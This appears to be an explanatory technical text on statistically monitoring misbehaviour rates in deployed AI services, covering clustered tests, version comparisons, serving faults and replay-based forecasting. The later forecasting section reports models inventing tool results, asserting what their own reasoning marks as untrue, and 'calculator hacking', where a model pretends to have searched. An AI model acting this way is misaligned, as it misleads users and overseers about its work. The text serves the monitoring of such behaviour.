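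For this problem, Abadie and colleagues cite Ibragimov and Müller, whose method calculates the result separately for each cluster and runs a t-test on those results. Suppose the flagged rates of six customers change by +0.6, +0.2, +0.9, −0.1, +0.7 and +0.7 points. The average is +0.5, with a standard error of 0.15, so *t* is about 3.3. With six results, the threshold at the 5% level is 2.57 instead of 1.96, so the rise is significant. The coin-toss permutation test has only 2⁶ = 64 possible outcomes here, and four are at least as extreme as the real one, so its p-value is 6.25% and it would not raise an alert.

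Capping the number of graded turns per account limits the influence of a few heavy accounts. If the operator grades at most one randomly chosen turn per account per day, the new account with 2% of the traffic contributes one turn instead of 40, and the measured rate stays close to 1%. Hinder and colleagues prove that if the streams are independent and follow the same process, taking one observation at a random time from each gives an i.i.d. sample, which supports the strictest cap of one turn per account in total.

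But the cap changes what the operator measures. An account with 20,000 turns now counts as much as one with ten, so the result is closer to an average over accounts than to a rate per turn. The 6,000 flagged turns a day from the new account may be the operator's most serious problem, and a capped sample would include almost none of them. Weighting by inclusion probability would recover the rate per turn, but also the account's large influence. Reporting the rate twice, with and without the largest accounts, is more informative.

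### Shocks that reach every user

Suppose a tax deadline doubles the number of long tasks for one day, and the rate rises to 1.5% across the whole service. Grouping turns by user does not help, because the deadline affects all users together. The cluster is now the day, so a comparison of two days has only one cluster on each side. The normal variation between days cannot be estimated from one old day and one new day.

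The operator can estimate it from the past. If 28 daily samples of 2,000 have a standard deviation of 0.30 points, sampling accounts for 0.22 of it, and the rest is the wandering of the true rate:

√(0.30² − 0.22²) ≈ 0.20 points.

A monitor can compare a new day directly with the average of the 28 earlier days, using their standard deviation as the measure of normal variation. That standard deviation already includes sampling error, clustering by user and ordinary shocks, so the monitor does not need to separate them. In a t-test, the new day has to differ from the average by about 0.62 points to be significant, so a single day is usually not enough to detect the 0.5-point rise.

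Adding past weeks is more useful. If the standard deviation between normal weeks is 0.11 points, the threshold falls from about 0.40 points with four past weeks to about 0.26 with 12. The past weeks must not overlap, and none may contain a known change. A week with an unusual event should stay in if such events will happen again, because removing it would make normal variation look smaller than it is.

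If bad days tend to follow one another, estimating weekly variation from daily variation as if days were independent gives too low a figure. Suppose the variation has a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring days, which halves with each further day. The weekly average then varies by 0.12 points, instead of the 0.08 expected for independent days. Block methods account for this dependence by resampling or shuffling stretches of consecutive days that are long enough to contain most of it. Using whole weeks as blocks also preserves the weekly cycle.

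A permutation test that shuffles blocks of logs requires a long history. With 12 old weeks and one new one, there are only 13 ways to choose which week is "new", so the smallest possible p-value is 1/13, or 7.7%. The operator needs at least 19 old weeks before a single new one can be significant at the 5% level. With 12 old weeks and two new ones, there are 91 ways to choose the new pair, and the smallest possible p-value is 1.1%. The test also assumes that the weeks are exchangeable, which steady growth in traffic would violate.

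When the operator knows what causes the variation, the test can take it into account. Cobb and Van Looveren compare old and new data at the same value of a recorded context, such as the time of day, and average the differences over the contexts in the new data. Shuffling the old and new labels at random would break the link between context and period, so their program estimates the probability that a turn with a given context is new and assigns labels with that probability. If the new sample covers only a weekend, old weekday turns have no chance of being labelled new, and the weekend is in effect compared with earlier weekends.

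If the context is the type of task, such a test should ignore a doubling of long tasks but could detect the model handling them worse. It still requires the turns to be independent once the context is known, so an unrecorded event can cause a false alarm. Cobb and Van Looveren note that practitioners often make the detector less sensitive instead, which also makes it miss changes that matter.

The methods differ in how they cope with few clusters, whether these are users, accounts or periods, and with shocks that reach all users.

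| Method | What it needs | Few clusters | Shock common to all users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cluster-robust error, or resampling of users | User identifiers and many users, none dominant | Error usually too small | Not covered |
| Permuting whole users | Users exchangeable between periods | Valid, but few possible p-values | Not covered |
| Cap per account | Account identifiers | Limits the largest accounts, but adds no clusters | Not covered |
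| Variance from past windows | Comparable periods without a known change | Usable with a wider t-test threshold | Covered if similar shocks occurred before |
| Permuting blocks of time | Exchangeable blocks longer than most of the dependence | Valid, but few possible p-values | Covered if similar shocks occurred before |

### Calibration on unchanged data

The check described earlier, which compares two random halves of unchanged data, can miss clustering if the operator splits turns instead of users. In the sample of 200 users with ten turns each, splitting the 2,000 turns at random gives a false alarm rate of about 5% with the ordinary two-proportion test, so the test appears valid. The rate rises to about 24% when the operator splits the users at random, which reveals the clustering.

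The operator can detect shocks that affect everyone only by comparing past periods with each other. In 100 separate pairs of past days, matched by weekday, a sound test at the 5% level would produce about five alerts. With the wandering described above, the ordinary test would produce about 14. Weekly comparisons are harder to check because half a year yields only 13 separate pairs, and a sound test would produce no alerts in about half of such checks.

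*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) builds this kind of comparison into its detector. The detector divides the original training set, a reference set and the newest data into batches, then measures the distances from the training batches to the reference batches and to the newest batches. If nothing changed during the reference period, the distances to the reference batches show how far apart batches normally are.

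### When betting tolerates dependence

As noted earlier, the bets tolerate dependence as long as past results never push the next turn's chance of a flag above 1%.

The order of grading can decide whether this condition holds. Suppose the operator draws turns at random from a completed log with a flagged rate of exactly 1%. Whatever the results so far, the next draw has almost exactly a 1% chance of a flag, even if all the flags come from one account. But if the operator grades all ten turns of one user in a row and ρ is 0.2, the chance after a first flag is 20.8%. The average multiplier for the next turn is then

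0.208 × 1.5 + 0.792 × 0.99495 = 1.10,

so the wealth tends to grow although nothing has changed. Placing one bet on each user's total avoids this, provided that users are independent of one another.

If the rate varies from day to day, the bets are no longer fair, even when turns are drawn at random. Suppose the rate is 1.2% on half of all days and 0.8% on the other half. Over 2,000 turns, expected wealth is multiplied by about 7.5 on a 1.2% day and by 0.13 on a 0.8% day. These average about 3.8, but a fair bet requires at most 1.

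The operator can repair this by betting once a day and multiplying the wealth by

1 + 50 × (the day's measured rate − 1%).

A day at 1.2% now multiplies the wealth by 1.1 and a day at 0.8% multiplies it by 0.9, which average exactly 1. The bet is fair however much the rate varies, as long as each day's expected rate, given the days before, is at most 1%. If the rate rises to 1.5%, though, the wealth takes about two weeks to reach 20, compared with a day and a half for bets on independent turns.

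Daily bets also fail if bad days tend to follow one another, because the expected rate after a day at 1.2% is then above 1%. The operator can bet on longer blocks or raise the limit to the highest expected rate during a normal run of bad days, but either choice delays detection further.

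## Several model versions and serving routes in one log

The sections so far assume that a single system answers every user on every day, but a large service usually runs several systems at once. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic serves its Claude models on three kinds of chip (AWS Trainium, NVIDIA GPUs and Google TPUs), and each needs its own optimisations. Two turns on the same day may also differ in model version, system prompt and available tools.

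A version label doesn't reliably identify the system that answered. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that a provider can change the software, the hardware or even the model behind an API endpoint advertised as one fixed version. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a method for checking models that other companies host, treats a serving route as a random process because the route can switch between copies of the model, number formats and routing rules from one period to the next.

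A log that mixes versions can still be i.i.d. If a coin toss sent each turn to either a version with a flagged rate of 1% or one with a rate of 1.5%, every turn would have the same 1.25% chance of a flag. The turns are no longer identically distributed when the versions' shares of traffic change, as they do during a rollout. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, describe how most online experiments at companies such as LinkedIn gradually raise a new version's share of the traffic to 100%. If the 1.5% version replaces the 1% version at ten percentage points of traffic a day, the overall flagged rate rises by 0.05 percentage points a day for ten days, although neither version has changed.

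Comparing versions is also unreliable when the version used depends on the task. Anthropic's Economic Index report *Learning curves* (2026) found that paying users of its chat product chose Opus, its most capable class of model, for 55% of computer and mathematical tasks but only 45% of educational ones. A difference between two versions' flagged rates can therefore partly reflect who uses each version and for what tasks.

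### When the better version looks worse

Suppose version A of the invented service mostly handles coding, while version B also attracts a lot of personal chat.

| | Version A: share of turns | Version A: flagged | Version B: share of turns | Version B: flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 90% | 1.0% | 60% | 0.8% |
| Personal chat | 10% | 5.0% | 40% | 4.0% |
| All turns | 100% | 1.4% | 100% | 2.08% |

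Version B has a lower flag rate than version A for both kinds of task, but its overall rate is about 50% higher. This happens because personal chat has a higher flag rate with both versions, and B handles four times as large a share of it as A does. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox.

*Beyond Basic A/B testing* (2025) describes an online test of a new algorithm for recommending advertisements. The new algorithm did better than the old one within segments of users, but the overall conversion rates were similar because people who seldom convert were more likely to be in the new algorithm's group. The measured gain was 1.84% in conversions per advertisement shown.

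Changing traffic shares can produce the same effect over time. In a marketing experiment in *Best of Three Worlds* (2024), an algorithm moved most traffic to message A after the eighth day. Message A had the better running average, although message B did better on most individual days. A rollout can skew a comparison between model versions in the same way. The invented service described earlier had a flagged rate of 1.1% on weekdays and 0.75% at weekends. Suppose a new version that behaves exactly like the old one gets 10% of traffic on weekdays and 50% at weekends, when fewer engineers worry about overload. Over the week, its flagged rate is 0.87% and the old version's is 1.04%. The new version seems safer only because a larger share of its traffic came at weekends.

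### Standardising to one mix

Standardisation removes this distortion by giving both versions the same mix of tasks:

standardised rate = Σ *w* × *r*, summed over all groups,

where *w* is a group's share of a chosen reference mix and *r* is the version's flagged rate in that group. With A's mix as the reference, version B scores 0.9 × 0.8% + 0.1 × 4% = 1.12%, compared with 1.4% for A. In the terms of the earlier formula for the flagged rate, the operator holds the traffic fixed and lets only the response vary.

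The choice of mix affects the size of the difference. With B's mix, A's rate is 2.6% and B's is 2.08%, so B's advantage grows from 0.28 to 0.52 percentage points. The choice can also change which version has the lower rate. If B's rate for personal chat were 6% instead of 4%, its overall rate would be 1.32% on A's mix, slightly lower than A's, but 2.88% on its own mix, higher than A's 2.6%. An operator should therefore report the rate for each group next to the standardised one.

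Standardisation does not remove sampling error. With 2,000 graded turns from each version, the difference of 0.28 points has a standard error of about 0.36 points. With 14,000 from each, the standard error is about 0.13 points, so the difference is just over two standard errors.

The same calculation helps when one version's traffic changes over time. Anthropic found that personal use grew from 35% to 42% of conversations in its chat product between November 2025 and February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. If personal conversations had a flagged rate of 5% and all others 1%, the growth in personal use alone would raise the overall rate from 2.4% to 2.68%. Weighting February's rates by November's mix would bring it back to 2.4%.

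Grouping conversations by task does not capture every difference between users. In the same report, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. The gap was about three points when comparing users within the same narrow task, and about four after also adjusting for model, country and type of use. If experienced users favour one version, standardising by task will leave some of their advantage in that version's score.

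The groups must also depend only on information available before the version responds. Grouping by the length of the whole conversation would be a mistake, because a version that gives poor answers may cause longer conversations. Grouping by the topic of the first message is safer.

### Traffic that only one version sees

Standardisation needs overlap, meaning that each version must have handled some turns in every group. If version A had never handled personal chat, the operator could not calculate its rate there from the log, and could compare the two versions only on coding. A little overlap is not much better. With 20 graded personal chats from A, the estimated rate of 5% would have a standard error of about 4.9 points. Personal chat has a weight of 40% in B's mix, so this contributes about two points of error to A's score on that mix.

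Safety systems can deliberately remove the overlap. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 run automatic checks on every request, and some higher-risk requests go to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The checks cover everything the model reads, including stored memories, files and search results, so the user's message may not show why the switch happened. The log has no Opus 5 answer to those requests, and the fallback model looks worse than it is because it receives unusually risky requests.

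Outside testers ran into a related problem with Claude Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the tester Artificial Analysis included the fallback model's answers in Fable 5's results, so the score combined both models' performance. Another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included the fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. In a third test, about 35% of tasks led to a refusal and a switch to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through, but only a separate log event recorded the switch. An operator who grouped those responses by requested model would have attributed Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5.

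### Assigning versions at random

Assigning users at random makes the two groups alike on average in every respect, including those the log does not record. The operator can assign them by hashing user identifiers with a salt that monitoring does not use. Both groups send messages on the same days, so weekends, tax deadlines and news stories affect them equally, and these shared shocks no longer distort the comparison as they did between one period and another.

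Suppose half the invented service's users get each version and the operator grades 1,000 turns a day from each half. After two weeks, each half has 14,000 graded turns, enough for about a 96% chance of detecting a difference between 1% and 1.5%. The earlier comparison of one week with another had the same chance, but here both versions run at the same time, so the effect of a bad week can't be mistaken for a difference between versions. Early in a rollout, when the new version has few users, it needs its own reservoir to supply that many turns.

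Randomly assigned groups can still differ by chance, especially when there are few independent units. The advertising test was randomised, but it covered few campaigns, and the groups ended up with different mixes of users. Standardising is therefore useful even in a randomised test.

Assigning each turn separately would create more independent units but mix the versions within conversations. If version A falsely claims to have finished a report and version B answers the next message, A's claim is in B's context and B may repeat it. Each version then repeats some of the other's errors, which tends to hide the difference between them. Assigning each user to one version avoids most of this. The operator can let conversations already under way at the switch finish on their old version or leave them out of the comparison.

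Memories that the service stores between conversations are harder to separate, because version B may keep reading A's notes for months. A randomised test then measures how B behaves with A's notes, which is what existing users will experience at first, but new users will not.

Williams and colleagues give a rough idea of how much an earlier model version's turns in a conversation can affect the next response. Using the same test setup, they had GPT-5.4 write the next response in conversations from its own deployment and from GPT-5.2's. The two misbehaviour rates differed by a factor of about 2.5 in the category with the largest gap. The conversations came from different months, so changes in what users asked may explain part of the difference.

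Some services have deliberately switched models within a conversation. In September 2025, OpenAI was testing a system that moved sensitive or emotional ChatGPT conversations to another model one message at a time, according to a statement by Nick Turley, then head of ChatGPT, reproduced in Willison (2025). In a randomised test, the operator should count turns answered by another model under the version assigned to the user. The result then measures the effect of releasing the version together with its routing rules. Dropping the rerouted turns would make the groups unequal again if the two versions reroute different requests.

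The test also assumes that one user's version does not affect another user's results. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) shows a LinkedIn test in which the estimated effect shrank as more people received the change, although a valid estimate should stay about the same. In a chat service, colleagues might share documents that different versions wrote, or a slow new version might take computing capacity from the old one. If colleagues affect each other, the operator can assign each company to one version, but this leaves fewer independent units.

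### How much rates vary without a new version

Without a randomised test, an operator often compares the weeks before and after a release. The weekly variation in OpenAI's ChatGPT data suggests that this comparison can mislead. Williams and colleagues measured variation as the larger rate divided by the smaller. For the median category of misbehaviour, variation was greater within a deployment than between adjacent ones. Above the 75th percentile, it was greater between deployments, so the largest changes came with new models.

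Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of misstating or inventing tool results rose from 65 to about 207 per 100,000 turns, while the rate of presenting uncertain information as certain barely moved, from 244 to 247. Ordinary weekly fluctuation could easily hide a change as small as the second, or be mistaken for one.

The study does not establish how much of the weekly variation came from users. The system prompt updates noted earlier may account for some of it, in which case behaviour changed while the model name stayed the same. Chance also plays a part. The sample for GPT-5 contained about 200,000 conversations over nearly 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week. At the measured rate of 5.6 per 100,000 turns, unsafe assistance with self-harm would appear less than once in an average week, so the weekly rate would vary even if nothing had changed. Williams and colleagues reduced this problem,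 but didn't remove it, by leaving out weeks with less than half the usual sample. They also left GPT-5.4 out of this analysis because its data covered too little of its deployment.

### Faults that affect a small share of requests

A fault in one route can be severe for the people it reaches and almost invisible in the overall rate. Suppose a fault doubles a flagged rate of 1% on 0.8% of requests. The rate for the whole log becomes

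0.992 × 1% + 0.008 × 2% = 1.008%.

To detect a change from *p*₁ to *p*₂ with 80% power at the 5% level, each of the two windows needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

graded turns. For a rise from 1% to 1.008%, that is about 24 million. At 2,000 a day, the operator would need about 33 years to grade one window. If the operator samples the affected route separately, the rise is from 1% to 2%, and about 2,300 graded turns per window are enough.

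Halving the affected share halves the difference in the overall rate, which roughly quadruples the required sample.

| Share of requests affected | Overall rate | Graded turns needed per window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8% | 1.008% | 24 million |
| 5% | 1.05% | 640,000 |
| 16% | 1.16% | 66,000 |
| 100% | 2% | 2,300 |

A uniform daily sample of 2,000 turns contains only about 16 from this route, so collecting 2,300 that way would take nearly five months. With a separate reservoir for the route, 2,300 turns could be collected and graded in just over a day.

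A more specific grader can also overcome dilution. Suppose a fault makes the model insert words in the wrong alphabet, and a simple program can search the whole log for them. If this normally happens ten times in a million turns, and the fault causes it in 1% of the 8,000 turns on the route, the daily count rises from about 10 to about 90. The operator would notice this increase even without knowing which route caused it.

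### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

The 0.8% in this example comes from a real incident. On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a context window of one million tokens. (Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes, and the context window is the amount of text it can take in at once.) On 29 August, a routine change in how the system spread its load sent many more short requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

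Two other faults began in late August. The first was a wrong setting on TPU servers, which sometimes made a model produce Thai or Chinese characters in response to English prompts, or make obvious errors in code. The second was a bug in the compiler, the software that translates programs for the chip, which was exposed by a change to the program that picks each next token. The bug sometimes excluded the most probable token. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

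The last column of the table is an inference from Anthropic's descriptions. Anthropic did not publish a test of these groupings.

| Fault | Dates | Models | Grouping that would probably have exposed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August until a fix that began on 4 September | Sonnet 4 | Server pool combined with length of request |
| Stray characters and errors in code | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Hardware |
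| Most probable token dropped | 25 or 26 August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5 | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Model and hardware, before and after the software release |

The server pool alone might not have been enough to isolate the routing error. If the long-context servers also handled many long requests correctly, those requests would have diluted the fault within the pool. The compiler bug would have been the hardest to isolate, because a log of conversations may not record the conditions that triggered it, such as batch size. Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 even after a long investigation.

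The shares also don't show how unevenly the routing error affected users. About 30% of Claude Code users active during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-ups were likely to go there too. This makes turns from the same user more alike than usual, so a test on the affected route needs more turns than the formula for independent turns gives.

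Anthropic had checked its releases with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measures, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups. It says these checks missed the faults partly because the evaluations were noisy and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so a wrong token did not always lead to a wrong final answer. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which made the complaints look random, and nobody immediately connected the jump in complaints on 29 August with the load change. Anthropic said it would start running continuous quality evaluations on its production systems, where a routing error can show up.

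### Anthropic's product changes in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traced several weeks of complaints about its coding agent to three changes in the software around the model. The API was unaffected. The groupings in the last column are again an inference.

| Change | Dates | Models | Grouping that would probably have exposed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
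| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Effort setting |
| Earlier reasoning repeatedly deleted in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Idle time combined with software build |
| System prompt told the model to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | System prompt version within each model |

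Anthropic lowered the default effort setting because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. In its tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users could switch back to high effort, but most kept the default. Comparing medium and high effort after 4 March would therefore suffer from self-selection, since people with harder tasks may have been more likely to switch. Comparing users who kept the default before and after that date, or randomising the default, would be more informative.

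Anthropic meant to clear the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the model gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier decisions. Idle sessions may differ from others even when the software works, for example because they involve longer projects. The useful comparison is therefore between idle sessions before and after 26 March, with sessions that were never idle as a check for other changes.

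The new prompt's instruction to write less took effect on 16 April, the day Anthropic released Opus 4.7. Comparing all traffic before and after that date would have mixed the effect of the prompt with that of the new model. Opus 4.6 also received the new prompt, so comparing only its sessions before and after the change would have isolated the prompt's effect better.

Anthropic had tested the instruction internally for several weeks and found no decline. During the later investigation, it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. A drop this small is easy to miss. If it meant a fall in the success rate from 70% to 67%, a comparison with 80% power would need about 3,800 independent tasks for each prompt. Running the same tasks with both prompts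 could reduce that number.

Staff use did not reveal the problems either. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* attributes this partly to employees running different builds from the public. Anthropic says an internal experiment with message queues and a change in how the program displayed reasoning also made the deletion bug harder to find. The display change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public build. Staff traffic was a poor substitute for customer traffic because it came from a different mix of builds and experiments. Anthropic now plans to have more employees use exactly the public version.

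InfoQ also reports user complaints that Claude Code passes some tasks to the smaller Haiku model and that this is visible only in detailed logs. A single turn can then contain work by two models, which a log with one model field per turn would not show.

### Searching for an unknown route

In all these cases, the operator learned which route or setting mattered only after an investigation. A monitor has to search many groups without knowing where a fault will appear. Suppose the invented service has 50 routes and tests each one for a doubling of the 1% rate. With a Bonferroni correction, each route needs about 5,000 graded turns per window instead of 2,300, or 250,000 in total. That is about a hundredth of what the whole-log test needs, but grading them by hand would still take 125 days, which is too long. An automatic grader that scored every turn would collect 5,000 in less than a day on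 a route with 0.8% of traffic. It would need nearly two days if sticky routing sent all ten of each affected user's turns to that route and the intraclass correlation were 0.2.

Combining fields quickly creates too many groups. Four versions, three kinds of hardware, five system prompts and ten server clusters make 600 combinations, many with little traffic. The operator can test each field separately first, which needs only 22 groups, and then examine combinations within any group that looks unusual. A fault limited to one combination is harder to detect this way, because each group also contains unaffected traffic.

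The team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran such a search in October 2025 after users complained about declining quality. According to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the team trained models to predict how many users kept using the product from hour to hour, based on fields such as the model, software build, operating system, server cluster, hardware and subscription plan. It also ran evaluations on each type of hardware. Both methods pointed to slightly worse performance on some older hardware, which OpenAI then removed.

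The team found no single large cause. It traced one complaint, that the model switched languages mid-sentence, to a bug that affected less than 0.25% of sessions. User reports that engineers could trace to the exact hardware were especially useful. The team also removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on or off) and moved all employees to the same setup as customers to narrow down the possible explanations.

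A company that uses another company's model usually cannot group its log this way. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li note in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) that hosted services rarely disclose detailed version identifiers, so a customer cannot tell a new model from a new safety policy, a server change or ordinary randomness. They recommend that customers test each category of their own tasks separately instead of relying on an overall score. In a small trial with 25 prompts and several Claude models, database and login functions stayed stable, while tasks that required structured output varied more.

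A database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a safety test the next, which the researchers took as a sign of a silent server change. But they ran each prompt only three to five times and found that the same prompt could pass in one run and fail in another, so chance is just as plausible an explanation.

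## Holding the prompts fixed to isolate the model

A customer who can't group a log by server or software build can still send the same prompts before and after a suspected change. An operator can do this too with prompts from its own log. This fixes the traffic, *P*(*x*), in the earlier formula for the flagged rate, so traffic drift can't explain a difference between the two sets of responses. The remaining explanations are a change in the model's behaviour, a change in the grader, and chance. Grading both sets together with the same grader rules out a change in the grader, although the grader may still misjudge one version's responses more often than the other's.

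Fixed prompts also allow a paired comparison, in which the operator subtracts the old result from the new one for each prompt. This removes the variation that arises because some prompts are much more likely than others to lead to a flag. Suppose that 2% of the invented service's prompts lead to a flag half the time with the old version and three-quarters of the time with the new one, and that the other 98% never do. The flagged rate then rises from 1% to 1.5%. If each version answers its own random sample of 2,000 prompts, the difference has a standard error of 0.35 percentage points, partly because one sample may contain more of the risky prompts. If both versions answer the same 2,000 prompts, the standard error falls to 0.22 points, about the same reduction as grading two and a half times as many responses from separate samples.

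Pairing reduces the variance less when flags are spread over many prompts. In the earlier example, long tasks made up 10% of turns and had a flagged rate of 5.5%, compared with 0.5% for other turns. If only the type of task affected the chance of a flag, pairing two versions with these rates would reduce the variance of the difference by about 2%.

Richter and colleagues' betting test, described earlier, also gives both versions the same prompts. The prompts for such a test can come from real conversations or a fixed list.

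### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues used real conversations to forecast how a new model would behave before its release. Their method, deployment simulation, works as follows:

1. Draw user turns uniformly at random from conversations with the current model.
2. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen user message, and delete the rest.
3. Have the new model write the next response.
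4. Search the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
5. Grade the responses for every behaviour on the list, and use the rates as forecasts.
6. After the release, grade real traffic in the same way and compare.

Because the sample is uniform, each behaviour's share of the new responses is a direct forecast of its rate in use. The method replaces only one response per conversation, so it can't show how users would have reacted to the new response. Simulating more turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments.

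The study covered the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. About 700,000 of its 1.3 million conversations came from GPT-5.4's deployment, and the researchers used these to check their forecasts for that model. They studied the two earlier releases retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they revised their forecasts after the release but before they looked at the real results.

Step 4 would have caught one new behaviour before release. A retrospective search of replayed responses found what the researchers call calculator hacking, in which models starting with GPT-5.1 sometimes used the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though they had run a search. This is the only such case, so it is little evidence of how often the search would miss something rarer. In 700,000 conversations, a new behaviour that occurs in 3 of every 100,000 turns would almost certainly appear at least ten times,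 but the search could still miss it.

### Forecasting the direction of a change

The researchers first checked whether the replay could predict which behaviours would become more or less common. They compared it with Challenging Prompts, an OpenAI evaluation built from production prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. That evaluation covers only nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 comparisons over the three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%).

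The comparison covers only thirteen cases. In five of them the replay was right and Challenging Prompts was wrong, and the reverse never happened. If the two methods were equally good and the cases independent, a split this one-sided would occur about 6% of the time. Three of the five cases concern extremist content, for which Challenging Prompts produced no unsafe responses from any model and so predicted no change.

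An operator also doesn't know before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Over all 27 comparisons, the replay was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

### Forecasting the rate itself

Overall, the replay did not beat the simplest forecast, which is that each behaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the replay was closer to the real rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better (*p* = 0.66). It was closer for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less.

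The table shows four of the behaviours, with rates per 100,000 turns.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Presenting as fact what the model's reasoning indicates is untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

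The replay correctly predicted that false claims about tools would triple. It also predicted a large rise in concealed uncertainty, but the rate barely changed. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which occurred at 21 times the predicted rate. Using the previous model's rate as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

The replay can therefore differ from live traffic even when the model's behaviour hasn't changed. This matters less for predicting whether a rate will rise or fall, because the researchers compared two replayed rates, and an error that affects both equally cancels out. An operator who wants to detect a change should likewise replay the prompts with both versions. Comparing the new version's replay with the old version's live traffic would mix the behaviour change with the replay error.

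### Old prompts and an imperfect replay

A forecast can go wrong because the prompts are out of date or because the replay does not reproduce the live system. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own deployment as well as from GPT-5.2's. Any gap between GPT-5.4's replayed responses to its own prompts and its live responses must come from the replay environment or from chance, since the model and the source of the prompts are the same. The gap between its replayed responses to the two sets of prompts shows the effect of using older conversations.

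The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was sampling software that differed from the live service's, and say they have since fixed this. In terms of the earlier formula, the replay held *P* fixed but accidentally changed *Q*, the way the system responds.

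Older prompts mattered less, but since rates also vary from week to week within a deployment, the researchers suggest using the most recent conversations.

Tools are harder to reproduce. A coding agent reads files, runs programs and sends network requests, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees, a language model simulated the tools. It could look up the original session, a copy of the code from the time of that session and a database of earlier tool results, and it had read-only access to network services.

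A second language model then compared a real and a simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated ending in 11.6% of cases when the simulator had none of these aids, and in 49.5% when the simulator had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Replaying the same model this way also gave misbehaviour rates similar to those in the real sessions, which realistic endings alone don't guarantee.

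Outsiders have no access to such logs, so the researchers repeated the ChatGPT forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The WildChat forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent production data. In 63.9% of cases, they correctly predicted which of two models would have the higher rate of a behaviour. This is better than chance, but too unreliable to determine whether a single behaviour has become more common.

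### Checking an API with a single token

A customer may only want to know whether the model behind an API has changed. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks. It also measured how often the same version gave a different answer when asked the same question again. Kaplan gives these rates as 2.8% and 7.0%.

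Benchmarks like these take thousands of requests. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, the DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

The study proposes a much cheaper check. Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every possible token a probability, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. The customer sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply and records the log probabilities of the top 5 to 20 tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so the customer repeats the request and compares averages:

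*S* = (1/*K*) × Σ |*a*new(*i*) − *a*old(*i*)|, summed over all *K* tokens *i*,

where *a*old(*i*) and *a*new(*i*) are token *i*'s average log probabilities in the old and new samples. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the method uses the lowest log probability in that reply.

Suppose three tokens have old averages of −0.20, −2.10 and −3.50, and new averages of −0.26, −1.95 and −3.35. The absolute differences are 0.06, 0.15 and 0.15, so their mean, *S*, is 0.12. A permutation test then shuffles the replies between the old and new samples to check whether this value is unusual.

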